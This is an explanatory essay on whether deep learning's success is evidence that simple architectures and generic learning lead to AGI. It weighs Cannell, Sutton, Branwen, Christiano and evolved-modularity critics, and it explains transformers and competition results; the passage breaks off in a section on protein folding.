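# Deep learning's success as evidence that simple architectures and generic learning lead to AGI

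## The claim and the terms it is made in

Deep learning is the training of many-layered artificial neural networks on data, and nearly all of today's leading AI systems are built with it. Researchers disagree about whether its success is evidence about the route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do, or learn to do, nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do it. Jacob Cannell wrote in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), an essay on the web forum LessWrong, that deep learning had shown that "simple architectures (priors) combined with universal learning is a path" to AGI, and perhaps the only viable one.

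Cannell pointed to a few years of results, in which deep networks had taken the lead on most of the key tests of image and speech recognition and on various language tasks, and had begun to master Atari video games. A reader replied that machine translation was still below human level after training on a million sentence pairs, and that the Atari scores were superhuman on some games and subhuman on others. The transformer, the network design behind most current general-purpose systems, did not appear until 2017. Cannell was therefore reasoning from systems, most of them good at only one kind of task, to a general system that nobody had built.

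### Networks, weights and training

An artificial neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, which is the strength of that connection, then adds the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The weights start out random, and the network can do nothing useful until training adjusts them. In a network for images, training produces feature detectors that no programmer wrote. The first layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

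Gradient descent moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Suppose the model is y = wx, with a single weight w that starts at 0, and the data is a single example in which x is 2 and y should be 6. The loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)², and its slope at any value of w is 8(w − 3). Each step multiplies the slope by a step size of 0.1 and subtracts the result from w.

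| Weight w | Prediction 2w | Loss | Slope | Next weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 36 | −24 | 2.4 |
| 2.4 | 4.8 | 1.44 | −4.8 | 2.88 |
| 2.88 | 5.76 | 0.0576 | −0.96 | 2.976 |

Each step moves the weight four fifths of the remaining distance to 3, where the prediction is exact. With a step size of 0.3, the weight would instead jump to 7.2, then to −2.88, landing farther from 3 each time.

Large models do the same thing with billions of weights. The backpropagation algorithm computes the slope for every weight in one pass, and the usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), averages the slopes over a small batch of examples before each step. Sejnowski (2020), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence*, traces the idea to the perceptron of the 1950s, a machine whose motors turned dials to adjust the weights. The largest networks were reaching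 a billion weights when he wrote, and they have grown a great deal since.

In the example above, a person chose the step size and the rule that the output is a weight times the input, rather than deriving them from the data. That rule is the model's architecture. An architecture fixes, before any learning, what connects to what and which operations the network applies. It also acts as a prior, which is anything that makes a learner favour some solutions over others before it has any data. The single data point fits y = 3x, y = x + 4 and y = 1.5x² equally well, but at x = 5 these formulas give 15, 9 and 37.5. The one-weight model can only learn y = 3x, because its architecture ruled out the other two formulas before training.

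Every learner needs some such bias. Özkural (2018), in *The Foundations of Deep Learning with a Path Towards General Intelligence*, takes this from the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm can be effective on all problems. A "simple" prior must therefore still contain some information. Cannell wrote that any practical learning system depends on good priors, and that deep learning's success was strong evidence that the ideal amount of prior information is "just a little". He placed this information in the overall plan of the network and in a small set of hyperparameters, the settings (such as the step size) that engineers choose before training.

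Real architectures have more built-in structure than the toy example. A convolutional network, long the standard design for vision, must process every small patch of an image in the same way. Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism*, a philosophical paper on what AI implies about human learning, that networks could feasibly learn visual recognition only with this kind of structure.

A benchmark is a standardised test, usually scored, that researchers use to compare systems on a fixed set of tasks. Pretraining is the first and largest training stage of a language model, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. The text itself supplies the right answers, so developers can use billions or trillions of examples without anyone labelling them. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety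 Report 2026*.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trying actions and adjusting to the reward they bring. Rewards can be very sparse. A chess program, for example, gets only a win or a loss at the end of a long series of moves, with no indication of which moves were good. As Rothschild explains, researchers dealt with this by training a network to predict how promising a position is, using the network's own estimates from later positions as the targets. The task then has a prediction, a target and an error, so gradient descent can train the network as it does with pictures. Developers of language models now also apply RL after pretraining, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics or working computer code.

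### The argument in five premises

Cannell made his inference in a single sentence, but it depends on five premises. He stated versions of the first three, and the conclusion also requires the other two.

1. Designers build little into the system before it learns.
2. One generic method does the learning.
3. The resulting systems came to lead benchmarks fast, and in domains that have little in common.
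4. The success comes from the simple design and the generic method, and not from human knowledge that entered by another door.
5. The same means can cover the remaining distance to AGI.

A system can satisfy one of premises 1 and 2 without the other, though the two are easily confused. Rothschild, for example, holds a view on which premise 2 is largely right but premise 1 is still open. He accepts the generic method with some enthusiasm. He says the same gradient-based training works for vision, language and game play, and that this vindicates an old idea in psychology, that one gradual, error-correcting process underlies many kinds of learning. But he denies that a shared learning rule shows an absence of domain-specific structure, and he gives the architectures a good part of the credit.

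In this argument, "universal" means that one method acquires skill in any domain from data, without parts designed for that domain. Cannell gave the example of a universal learner that becomes a visual system when fed images and a speech recogniser when fed speech. This sense of "universal" is separate from the mathematical result that large networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, which concerns what a network could represent and leaves open what training will find.

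The rest of the argument depends on the observation in premise 3. A method may succeed in one field because it happens to suit that field, but image recognition, speech and video games share so little that luck is a poor explanation for success in all of them. The speed also matters, because engineers would probably have needed longer if they had had to craft a new solution for each domain. The significance of a benchmark lead is less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that results on tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice.

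Premise 4 is about causes, and human knowledge can contribute in several ways. People labelled the training images, wrote the sentences and their translations, and tuned the networks. The reader who answered Cannell in 2015 objected that deep learning had so many architectural variants and settings to adapt to each task that choosing them was a non-trivial learning problem of its own. Rothschild adds a contribution that is easier to overlook, the insight that writing, drawing and playing chess could all become prediction tasks with a usable error signal. He thinks faster chips and larger datasets would have achieved little without it. His point only partly weakens premise 4, because people needed to think of predicting the next word only once and could then apply it to every subject that people write about, whereas labelling and task-by-task tuning must be repeated for each new domain.

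Cannell's summary was that only the data matters in the end. This both supports and weakens premise 4. It implies that hand-built machinery deserves less credit, as he intended, but also that the credit belongs to the data, which in the case of language people produced.

Premise 5 is the step from deep learning's past success to a claim about AGI. Cannell supported it by estimating, from computing power, that AGI could arrive at about the time people can train networks with roughly as many neurons and synapses as the brain. That estimate draws on his wider theory that the brain is itself a general learner. A critic can accept everything about the past success and still reject this step by arguing that the tasks not yet mastered differ in kind from those already mastered.

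Premise 5 is also open to interpretation because it is unclear how much "the same means" covers. Until recently, most progress came from larger models with more data and computation in the initial training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from later training stages and from extra computation while the model is in use. Someone who counts these additions as universal learning will see recent progress as support for premise 5, while someone with a stricter idea of "simple" and "universal" can see it as a sign that the original method needed additions. Neither reading is absurd, but a forecaster who switches between them as results come in is no longer testing the premise.

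### How strong a conclusion

In the same essay, Cannell calls deep learning's success "indirect support" for his theory of the brain and "strong evidence" about the right amount of prior information, but writes of "proving" when he discusses AGI. The argument cannot be expected to prove its conclusion, because premise 5 concerns systems that did not exist. The conclusion also has stronger and weaker versions, which need different premises.

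The weakest version is that simple priors plus universal learning are *a* path to AGI, meaning that people who keep to this approach can get there. It depends on premises 1 and 2, which define the approach, and on premise 5. The benchmark record is relevant only as evidence for premise 5. The claim can hold even if premise 4 is much weakened. If much of the competence of language models derives from human writing, the approach can still lead to AGI, provided that the writing, or something that can replace it, does not run out first.

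Calling this the *most likely* path compares it with others, and that comparison requires premise 4 to hold in full. If the victories came mainly from human data, or from the money and hardware that went to one approach, a rival with the same resources might have done as well. The comparison also requires an estimate of how the rivals would fare, which the five premises leave out. Benchmarks provide part of that estimate, since different methods can be compared on the same test. Cannell was mainly thinking of one rival, hand-engineering each cognitive mechanism. He judged the learning route "vastly more likely" to succeed, but he made that judgement about an extreme case in which the brain inherits almost no prior information that matters.

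The claim that simple architectures and generic learning are the *only viable* path to AGI requires all five premises and a further one, that every other route fails or takes too long to matter. A record of success, however long, cannot establish that further premise because it contains no information about routes that nobody has seriously tried, so Cannell was right to qualify the claim with "perhaps". A general learner with a hand-built memory or planning component relies neither on learning alone nor on engineering every faculty by hand. If such a mixed design reached AGI, the claim would be false even if premises 1 to 5 were all true.

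Sejnowski, who helped develop the multilayer networks of the 1980s, stops short of all three versions. He calls deep learning foundational for AGI but thinks autonomy and general intelligence will take major breakthroughs. He expects some of the ideas to come from parts of the brain outside the cortex, the region that inspired deep learning. If he is right, today's method is one component of the eventual system, and premise 5 is false as it stands. *A Decade Later* (2025), an anniversary post from Vast.ai, the company Cannell founded and runs, says that ten years of progress have validated the idea that learning, rather than pre-engineered structure, is the key to intelligent systems. The company has an interest in this claim, and even if the claim is true, it confirms only premises 1 and 2 and doesn't show how much more is needed to reach AGI.

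## Who has argued for the view, and who against

Cannell was one of several writers who drew conclusions about the future of AI from the success of learning systems. Rich Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from seventy years of AI research, and Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, argued mainly from one language model, GPT-3. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued more cautiously in 2016 that AGI might arrive without any new ideas about intelligence, and that people should prepare for that. The opponents were evolutionary psychologists, who think the human mind is a collection of specialised mechanisms, and AI researchers who expected to discover the algorithms of intelligence one at a time.

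### The universal learning machine

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell defines a universal learning machine by a prior over possible programs, a utility function that determines what counts as reward, and a learning algorithm. The machine turns a stream of observations into a stream of actions using an internal program that it keeps revising. With each new observation, it uses some computation to shift weight towards programs with higher expected reward. It also applies this process to its own workings, so it can get better at learning. The machine therefore programs itself, unlike an ordinary computer, which can run any program but needs somebody to write it.

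A designer could build any amount of ready-made skill into the prior, making the machine universal in name only. Cannell concedes this, but he expects the prior to be extremely small, measured in bits, compared with what the machine learns. Without this expectation, the definition would exclude almost nothing. He expects an untrained machine to contain a little code for the learning machinery and otherwise mostly random noise.

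Cannell's main aim was to explain the brain. His universal learning hypothesis is that people learn all significant mental algorithms, and that only the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits are innate. The rival evolved modularity hypothesis is that much of the mind's machinery is innate and specific to particular problems. Cannell thinks the two differ over how much domain-specific information comes from the genome and how much a person acquires by general learning.

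His direct evidence for the hypothesis came from neuroscience. He told a commenter that deep learning helps indirectly, by showing how a simple universal algorithm could produce the complex, specialised circuits of the cortex. In his essay, deep learning therefore supports the conclusion about AGI both directly and through a theory of the brain, which implies that a general learner can reach human intelligence. A reader who accepts both arguments risks counting the same benchmark results twice.

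### The bitter lesson

Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, bases his argument on the falling price of computation. The price does not fall far during a typical research project, so researchers who want better results build in what they know about the problem. This helps at first, but the gains level off, and a method that can use more computation eventually does better. Sutton names two kinds of method that seem to benefit from extra computation without limit: search, in which a program examines many possibilities, and learning.

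Sutton finds this pattern in four fields. Chess researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Search also succeeded in Go about twenty years later, with learning from self-play as an important addition. In the 1970s, statistical methods won a speech recognition competition against systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract, and deep learning has since relied on human knowledge even less. In vision, researchers replaced hand-designed edge detectors and shape descriptions with networks that build in little more than convolution and a few invariances. Sutton concludes that researchers should stop building in simple accounts of space, objects or other agents, and should build in only methods that can discover such things.

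Sutton's evidence overlaps only partly with Cannell's. Sutton himself says that learning did not play a big role in the 1997 chess program, so the program's victory is not evidence for premise 2, that one generic method does the learning.

The victory depended on human knowledge as well as search. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer who replied to Sutton as a self-described outsider, points out that the program, IBM's Deep Blue, examined about 200 million positions per second but evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. One feature, which was critical in the second game of the match, gave a rook about half the usual credit for an open file if the pawn blocking it might capture an enemy pawn. Nielsen accepts that DeepMind's AlphaZero, which later taught itself chess from the rules alone, supports Sutton. But he guesses that Deep Blue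 would have easily beaten the same approach in 1997, though he admits he has no evidence for this.

Nielsen's main objection to Sutton is that he says general methods "ultimately" win without giving a time scale. If hybrids of built-in knowledge and heavy computation tend to arrive first, the first AGI could be a hybrid. Cannell's claim about the only viable path to AGI would then be false, even if a purer learning system later surpassed the hybrid, as Sutton would predict.

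Sutton's choice of fields also affects how far the lesson extends. Nielsen mentions integer factorisation, where better algorithms from human mathematicians have achieved far more than faster hardware. He also quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on problems that are nearly hopeless for standard deep learning but become workable once researchers build in the known symmetries. Nielsen also quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who suggests that the lesson applies more where people's knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. That describes much of everyday perception and language, but not some scientific work.

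### GPT-3 and the two scaling hypotheses

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. Although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text, it could do arithmetic, translate, unscramble anagrams and solve analogies from a college entrance test when given a few examples. Branwen calls this ability to learn a task from examples meta-learning, and stresses that no part of the design was meant to produce it. He had expected the benefits of size to be shrinking by then.

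He also explains why predicting text might force a network to acquire general abilities. An untrained model needs 8 bits to specify each character. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, its sentences start to make sense. People need about 0.7 bits.

The later gains are small but hard to achieve. Branwen gives the example "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random wastes one bit, or less than 0.02 bits per character over the 73-character sentence. Calling someone dead ten sentences after calling him alive adds even less per character on average. To remove all such errors, a model would have to keep track of causes, people and arguments.

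Branwen admits he had never found this reasoning convincing. It describes what a perfect predictor would need, but training might run out of text or stall at surface patterns before producing one. He changed his mind because GPT-3 worked, so his case depends more on one observed result than on the theory.

He drew the strong scaling hypothesis from this result. The hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture they can enlarge and apply fairly uniformly, they need only train ever larger networks. More sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. He cites Cannell's essay for the idea that the brain has such a uniform design.

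Branwen contrasts this with a weak scaling hypothesis, which he attributes to DeepMind. On this view, researchers must find the right algorithms by replicating a mammalian brain module by module, inventing and tuning each piece before assembling the whole. Each piece may still need to be very large, so both hypotheses imply that AGI needs a lot of computation, but they differ on how much people must invent. Branwen was describing DeepMind's strategy as an outsider, and he thought the strategy would take another decade or two if all went well.

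DeepMind did not keep to that strategy for long. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen reports that DeepMind and Google Brain were by then prioritising scaling. He also says he had once had hopes for automated searches for better architectures, but that these wasted computation compared with enlarging a standard model. His later notes on his own forecasts are more mixed. He had predicted that lasting learning from experience would come naturally to networks that keep training, and he says research still supports this but nobody yet uses it in practice. In 2025 he marked as unproven his prediction that size would make vision systems robust against images altered to fool them.

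### Prosaic AGI

Christiano used the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that can replicate human behaviour without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. In 2016 he put the chance that people would build one at more than 10 per cent, and he saw no convincing argument against the possibility. He also thought the previous thirty years had shown that learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation can do surprisingly well compared with approaches that require an understanding of how to think.

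A probability of this size was high enough to help him set priorities for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Researchers could already roughly describe a prosaic system, so they could begin work immediately. Even an AGI that depended on new ideas would probably share many techniques with current systems. An early AGI was also more likely to be prosaic, and he guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within fifteen years.

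Christiano's position is the hardest of the four to refute because he predicts so little. A critic would have to argue that the probability is close to zero, not just that deep learning's record falls short of proof.

### The modular mind

Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, describe the human mind as a set of information-processing machines that natural selection designed to solve the problems of hunter-gatherers, a theory known as evolved modularity. A problem counts only if it recurred throughout the history of the species and solving it affected how many offspring people had. Examples include recognising faces, interpreting threats and acquiring language. On this view, people manage mathematics and driving as a by-product of circuits that evolved for other purposes.

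Cosmides and Tooby opposed the view, common in the social sciences, that a few general-purpose mechanisms such as learning and imitation shape the whole mind and have no content of their own. In *Origins of domain specificity* (1994), they wrote as if psychologists had already established that human performance requires domain-specific machinery. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology*, the modular view also rejects the all-purpose problem solvers of early AI. Those programs applied general rules that programmers had written, so their failures are weak evidence about networks that learn from large amounts of data.

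The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues against a general-purpose learner in *The mind is a system of modules shaped by natural selection*, a chapter from the early 2000s. He uses "module" loosely for a separable working part, like the tape deck in a hi-fi system. He argues that evolution tends to add special-purpose parts, and that no animal has one sense organ that does the work of eyes, ears and nose. In his view, a general learner would be slow because many tasks would compete for the same apparatus, and specialised rivals would outcompete it. He also argues that some subjects, above all language, would be impossible to learn without substantial innate assumptions.

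Carruthers thinks the argument from computation may be the most important. He assumes that the mind works by computing. If a process had to consult everything a person believes, there would be so many combinations that the computation would never finish. He concludes that the mind must consist wholly or largely of parts that each work without most of the information held in the others.

Carruthers thinks most modules are learning systems, and he accepts that the modules for vocabulary and for object shape could use the same learning algorithm. He claims that many separate learning mechanisms evolved, each for its own domain. Finding one algorithm that works in many domains does not refute this claim, although it weakens some of his supporting arguments.

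The argument from computation is one of these. GPT-3 stores everything it has learned in a single set of weights and makes each prediction by passing numbers through them, without searching through separate beliefs, so it avoids the explosion Carruthers describes. Human reasoning may work quite differently, though. His remarks about AI are also out of date. He wrote that almost everyone in the field assumed modularity, and that neural networks had succeeded mostly in pattern recognition. His argument about language holds up better, because a child learns to speak from far less language than a model like GPT-3 processes in training.

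Cannell draws the opposite conclusion, that evolution should favor a compact general learner over a large stock of innate algorithms. He argues that cells use energy to copy every extra bit in the genome, and that evolution finds simple designs exponentially more easily. He admits that these considerations are difficult to quantify. Carruthers's claim that a general learner would lose to specialists is also difficult to quantify. Deep learning is relevant to one step in this dispute, whether a general learner can be powerful at all.

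### What each position predicts

Cosmides and Tooby wrote about evolved modularity in people, and Cannell drew out its implications for AGI. The table lists the route to AGI we should expect if each position is right, and a result that would count against it.

| Position | Expected route to AGI | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal learning hypothesis | Train a general learner of roughly the brain's capacity | General learners stay weak in some domains despite ample data and computation |
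| Bitter lesson | Improve search and learning as computation gets cheaper | Systems with built-in knowledge keep their lead as computation grows |
| Strong scaling hypothesis | Enlarge one simple network, its data and its computation | Larger networks stop gaining new abilities |
| Weak scaling hypothesis | Invent an algorithm for each major brain function, enlarge each and combine them | One uniform network acquires these functions without separate inventions |
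| Prosaic AGI | Current techniques may be enough | AGI arrives only after a new idea about intelligence |
| Evolved modularity, applied to AI | Solve many separate engineering problems, domain by domain | One general learner matches the specialists in most domains |

The evidence for the strong scaling hypothesis is also evidence against the weak one, since both concern what a uniform network will learn by itself. The bitter lesson and evolved modularity conflict much less than the two hypotheses do. Evolution may have filled the human brain with specialised mechanisms while engineers, who have far more computation each decade, do better with general ones.

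### The Watson exchange

In 2015 a critic on LessWrong told Cannell that he was seriously misrepresenting deep learning's success. The critic objected that researchers tuned their networks to each task, and argued that evolution would have had the same reason to specialise. His counterexample was Watson, the IBM system that beat champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson used neural networks as subroutines in a larger design that was neither simple nor brain-like. He claimed that a single deep network with the same computing resources would perform worse.

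Cannell replied that Watson was not an AGI. The critic answered that this was hardly an argument, since no AGI existed. The critic had a point, because Cannell's own evidence came from narrow systems and he could not reasonably dismiss a contrary result for coming from one.

They also disagreed about what counts as a neural network. The critic pointed out that DeepMind's Atari player had no memory, and that DeepMind's remedy, the neural Turing machine, combined a network with something like a database. Cannell still considered this a pure neural network, because a universal learning algorithm adjusted all its weights. The critic objected that this definition would include almost any machine learning system. It does make Cannell's view harder to refute, since engineers could add many specialised parts without his having to count them as evidence against it.

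The critic predicted that over the next five to ten years engineers would turn to specialised modules, giving vision networks built-in geometry and language networks a structure suited to language. According to Branwen, by 2020 networks with the same simple architecture were competitive with the best and most complex alternatives in both text and images. Two years later, Branwen wrote that entire subfields of language research had basically died off. Cannell had replied to the critic that neural networks still had substantial room for improvement, especially in learning from unlabelled data, which is how GPT-3 later learned.

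The claim about Watson is harder to settle, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 with far more computation than anyone gave a text network in 2015. The critic may well have been right about what a single network could do with Watson's resources, but he mistakenly treated those resources as fixed, an error Sutton later described.

### A modest lesson from the same success

Rothschild, writing in June 2026, uses deep learning's success to answer a different question. He asks what we would learn about human learning if current AI systems turned out to be useful models of it. His answer is a modest form of associationism, the theory that people and animals learn by forming and adjusting associations in response to experience, as Pavlov's dog came to expect food when a bell rang. He leaves it to psychology and neuroscience to find out whether AI systems are useful models of human learning.

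Deep learning uses the same learning rule across domains, which lends support to associationism. Rothschild considers this a stronger kind of uniformity than rival theories offer. Bayesian theories of the mind, for example, also apply one principle everywhere, but the learner needs a new set of hypotheses in each domain, whereas gradient descent needs no explicit list.

Rothschild thinks deep learning's success most weakens the argument that generic learning mechanisms can't account for human abilities. He quotes Carruthers, who wrote in 2002 that there were "principled reasons" why neural networks could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. Neural networks have since beaten people at chess and Go and solved Mathematical Olympiad problems, and Rothschild no longer finds the objection plausible. He thinks the same results undermine an argument dating back to Plato,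 that much knowledge must be innate because nobody can explain how people could learn it.

Rothschild still allows for innate structure. Developmental psychologists have evidence that children approach number, space and other people's actions with biases specific to each domain, and the performance of AI systems does not affect that evidence. Sutton doubts the whole comparison with nature, and said in 2025 that animals do not learn from examples that come with correct answers. Rothschild replies that brains may construct the answers themselves, by predicting what comes next and then checking the prediction.

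The associationist lesson also covers only part of how AI systems work. Gradual error correction produces a language model, but the model may then solve a problem in a chain of steps that looks more like reasoning than conditioning. For image generators, developers train a network to predict random noise that they have added to pictures. The system then makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, following a procedure that the developers designed rather than one the network learned.

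The last limit Rothschild describes matters most for AGI. He does not think researchers can turn every problem into a prediction task that networks can solve. Even with extensive data, he writes, today's networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations of objects that obey them. Premise 5, that the same means can take AI the rest of the way to AGI, therefore holds only if researchers find suitable prediction tasks for the missing abilities or AI systems learn to find them.

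## Simple architectures: how little is built in

The first premise of Cannell's argument is that designers build little into a system before it learns. The transformer is a natural test of this premise, because researchers now use it for images and proteins as well as language. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. The best translation networks of the time were complicated recurrent or convolutional designs, many of which also used a mechanism called attention. The transformer kept attention but dropped recurrence and convolution. It scored 28.4 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, over 2 points better than the best earlier result, and took much less time to train. It also did well at parsing the grammar of English sentences.

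### Inside a transformer

In *microgpt* (2026), Andrej Karpathy, a researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, builds a transformer small enough to follow by hand. After training on 32,000 first names, it produces new ones such as "kamon" and "karai". It has the same parts as a large language model, with minor simplifications.

The program first turns text into tokens, which are units from a fixed list. Large models use common chunks of characters, while Karpathy uses the 26 letters and a marker for the start and end of a name. The network has a learned list of 16 numbers for each token and another for each position in the name. It adds the two lists, so an "m" in second place starts with different numbers from an "m" in third place.

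Next, attention moves information between positions. From the numbers at each position, the network computes three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at all positions so far, and scores each position by how well its key matches the query. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values.

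Suppose the network has read "emm" and must predict the next letter. Karpathy suggests that the query at the second "m" might come to match the keys of recent vowels. Say the "e" scores 2, while the start marker and both m's score 0. The network raises 2.718 to the power of each score, which gives 7.39 for the "e" and 1 for each of the others, then divides each result by the total, 10.39. The "e" gets 71 per cent of the weight, and the other three get just under 10 per cent each. Training sets the parameters that produce the queries and keys, so no programmer has to write a rule for finding vowels.

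A feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. It expands the 16 numbers to 64, sets the negative ones to zero and reduces the result back to 16. Both steps add their output to their input instead of replacing it, which makes networks with many layers easier to train. Large transformers repeat the pair of steps dozens of times, with new weights each time, but Karpathy's network runs them only once. Finally, the network gives each of the 27 tokens a score for how likely it is to come next.

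| Part of Karpathy's network | Weights |
|---|---|
| Token lists | 27 × 16 = 432 |
| Position lists | 16 × 16 = 256 |
| Attention | 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 |
| Feed-forward layer | 2 × 16 × 64 = 2,048 |
| Output scores | 27 × 16 = 432 |
| Total | 4,192 |

Over 1,000 training steps, the average loss falls from about 3.3 to 2.37. A loss of 3.3 is equivalent to guessing among 27 equally likely characters, and a loss of 2.37 is equivalent to guessing among about 11.

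The design makes some assumptions about its data. The designer has to decide how to split the data into a series of tokens. The network uses the same weights at every position, which assumes that a pattern found in one place is worth looking for in others. A language model can use only earlier tokens to predict the next one. Attention doesn't account for the order of those tokens, so the designer has to add information about position.

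None of these assumptions is about words, grammar or names, and they are weaker than those of older designs. A convolutional network assumes that neighbouring pixels matter most to each other. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), the main recurrent design before 2017, reads one token at a time and has to compress everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. A transformer can connect the first token to the last as easily as two neighbours, but it has to learn from data which connections are useful.

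### The code and the weights

Karpathy's program is 200 lines of Python, including the training method. His larger teaching programs are also short. *nanoGPT* (2023) trains medium-sized models with about 600 lines, and *llm.c* trains GPT-2 with just over 1,000 lines of C, according to Willison (2024). A fuller system, *nanochat* (2025), has around 8,000 lines and includes a web page for chatting with the model. Four hours of training on rented chips costs about $100 and produces a model that can hold a conversation. After twelve hours, the model slightly outperforms GPT-2.

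At 40 characters a line, 8,000 lines of code take up about 320 kilobytes. GPT-2's 1.6 billion weights take up 3.2 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 10,000 times as much. For the 200-line program, the code and the weights each take up about 8 kilobytes. The ratio of weights to code rises with scale because the code barely needs to grow when the weights do. At large scale, the ratio fits Cannell's expectation of a tiny prior.

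The number of weights somewhat overstates what a network has learned, because many weights are redundant. DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, kept 97 per cent of the original's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer weights. Redundancy on that scale makes little difference to a ratio of 10,000.

The count of code has larger gaps. It leaves out the training data, the work of choosing that data, and supporting software such as the CUDA system that llm.c uses to run on Nvidia's chips, although the 200-line program needs only Python. It also omits the trial and error behind each line. Expanding 16 numbers to 64 takes a few characters of code, but somebody had to find out that a factor of four works well.

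Karpathy calls everything beyond his 200 lines "just efficiency". That is a fair description of the algorithm, but efficiency can determine which systems anyone can afford to train.

### General networks in place of specialised ones

Researchers can test the premise more directly by replacing a specialised network with a general one. Google researchers did this for images in 2020 with the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million labelled photographs, but better after pretraining on about 300 million images. The transformer had to learn from examples to treat all parts of a picture alike, as convolutional networks do by design. That built-in rule greatly reduced the data convolutional networks needed, but it was no longer an advantage once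 enough data was available.

MLP-Mixer (2021), also from Google, removed even more structure. It used no attention, yet came close to the best networks when trained on enough data. Branwen had already noted in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that fully connected networks, which are hard to simplify further, work surprisingly well for many tasks. *Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann et al., 2023) tested such networks on images and found that they improved greatly with scale but remained well behind on harder tests.

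*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith et al., Google DeepMind, 2023), however, found that convolutional networks reached accuracy similar to that of the largest vision transformers when trained with similar computing budgets. Much of the transformer's apparent advantage in vision therefore came from the scale of its training. These results support the view that a vision system needs little built-in structure, but they don't show that removing structure in itself improves the system.

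#### Competitive programming

People can also build in structure outside the network, in the procedure for using it. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two of OpenAI's systems on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest in which school students try to solve six programming problems. Each problem has several subtasks that earn points separately, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

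The first system, o1-ioi, combined a language model that had extra training in programming with a selection procedure that OpenAI's engineers designed for the contest. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask. The procedure ran them on 256 test inputs, which the model also generated, and grouped programs that gave identical outputs. It ranked the groups with a scoring formula that the engineers had tuned on earlier contests, then submitted programs in rotation, starting with the hardest subtask.

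The second system, o3, had no such procedure. It wrote about 1,000 candidates per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation.

| System | IOI 2024 points (of 600) | Rating on Codeforces, a contest website |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, no selection procedure | 156 | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 213 | 2214 |
| o3 | 395.64 | 2724 |

The hand-made procedure added 57 points at the olympiad. Moving to o3 added another 183 and took the score past the gold-medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI reports that o3 had picked up part of the procedure during reinforcement learning. When an answer is hard to check, o3 often writes a slow but simple program and compares its outputs with those of the faster solution.

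The comparison does not isolate the effect of the hand-made procedure, because o3 also had much more reinforcement learning, and the version tested on the olympiad problems had more recent training data. OpenAI does not report a score for o3 with the old procedure added. A strong model could do well without such a procedure, but it might have done better with one.

Weaker models clearly do gain from hand design. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA generated many programs, grouped and ranked them, and used a submission schedule much like OpenAI's. They reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, and describe this as the first such result with an open-weight model. Engineers who can't train a stronger model can still improve their results this way, as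 Sutton's account of the short run would predict.

#### Olympiad mathematics

Google DeepMind's entry for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad combined two specialised systems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, while AlphaGeometry 2 paired a language model with a hand-built program for geometric deduction. People first translated the problems into formal language. The two systems earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score, and took up to three days on a single problem.

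In 2025, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 points, enough for a gold medal. They worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. Google DeepMind still gave its model a selection of good solutions to learn from and some general hints about olympiad problems. The two contests also set different problems, so the difference in scores does not measure how much the specialised parts contributed. But the 2025 results show that a system can reach this level without a formal language or a geometry program.

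#### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence, and its designers built in a lot of biology and geometry. It lines up related sequences from other organisms, because two positions that tend to change together are probably in contact. It also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. For every three amino acids, "triangle updates" adjust each pair's entry using the entries for the other two pairs.

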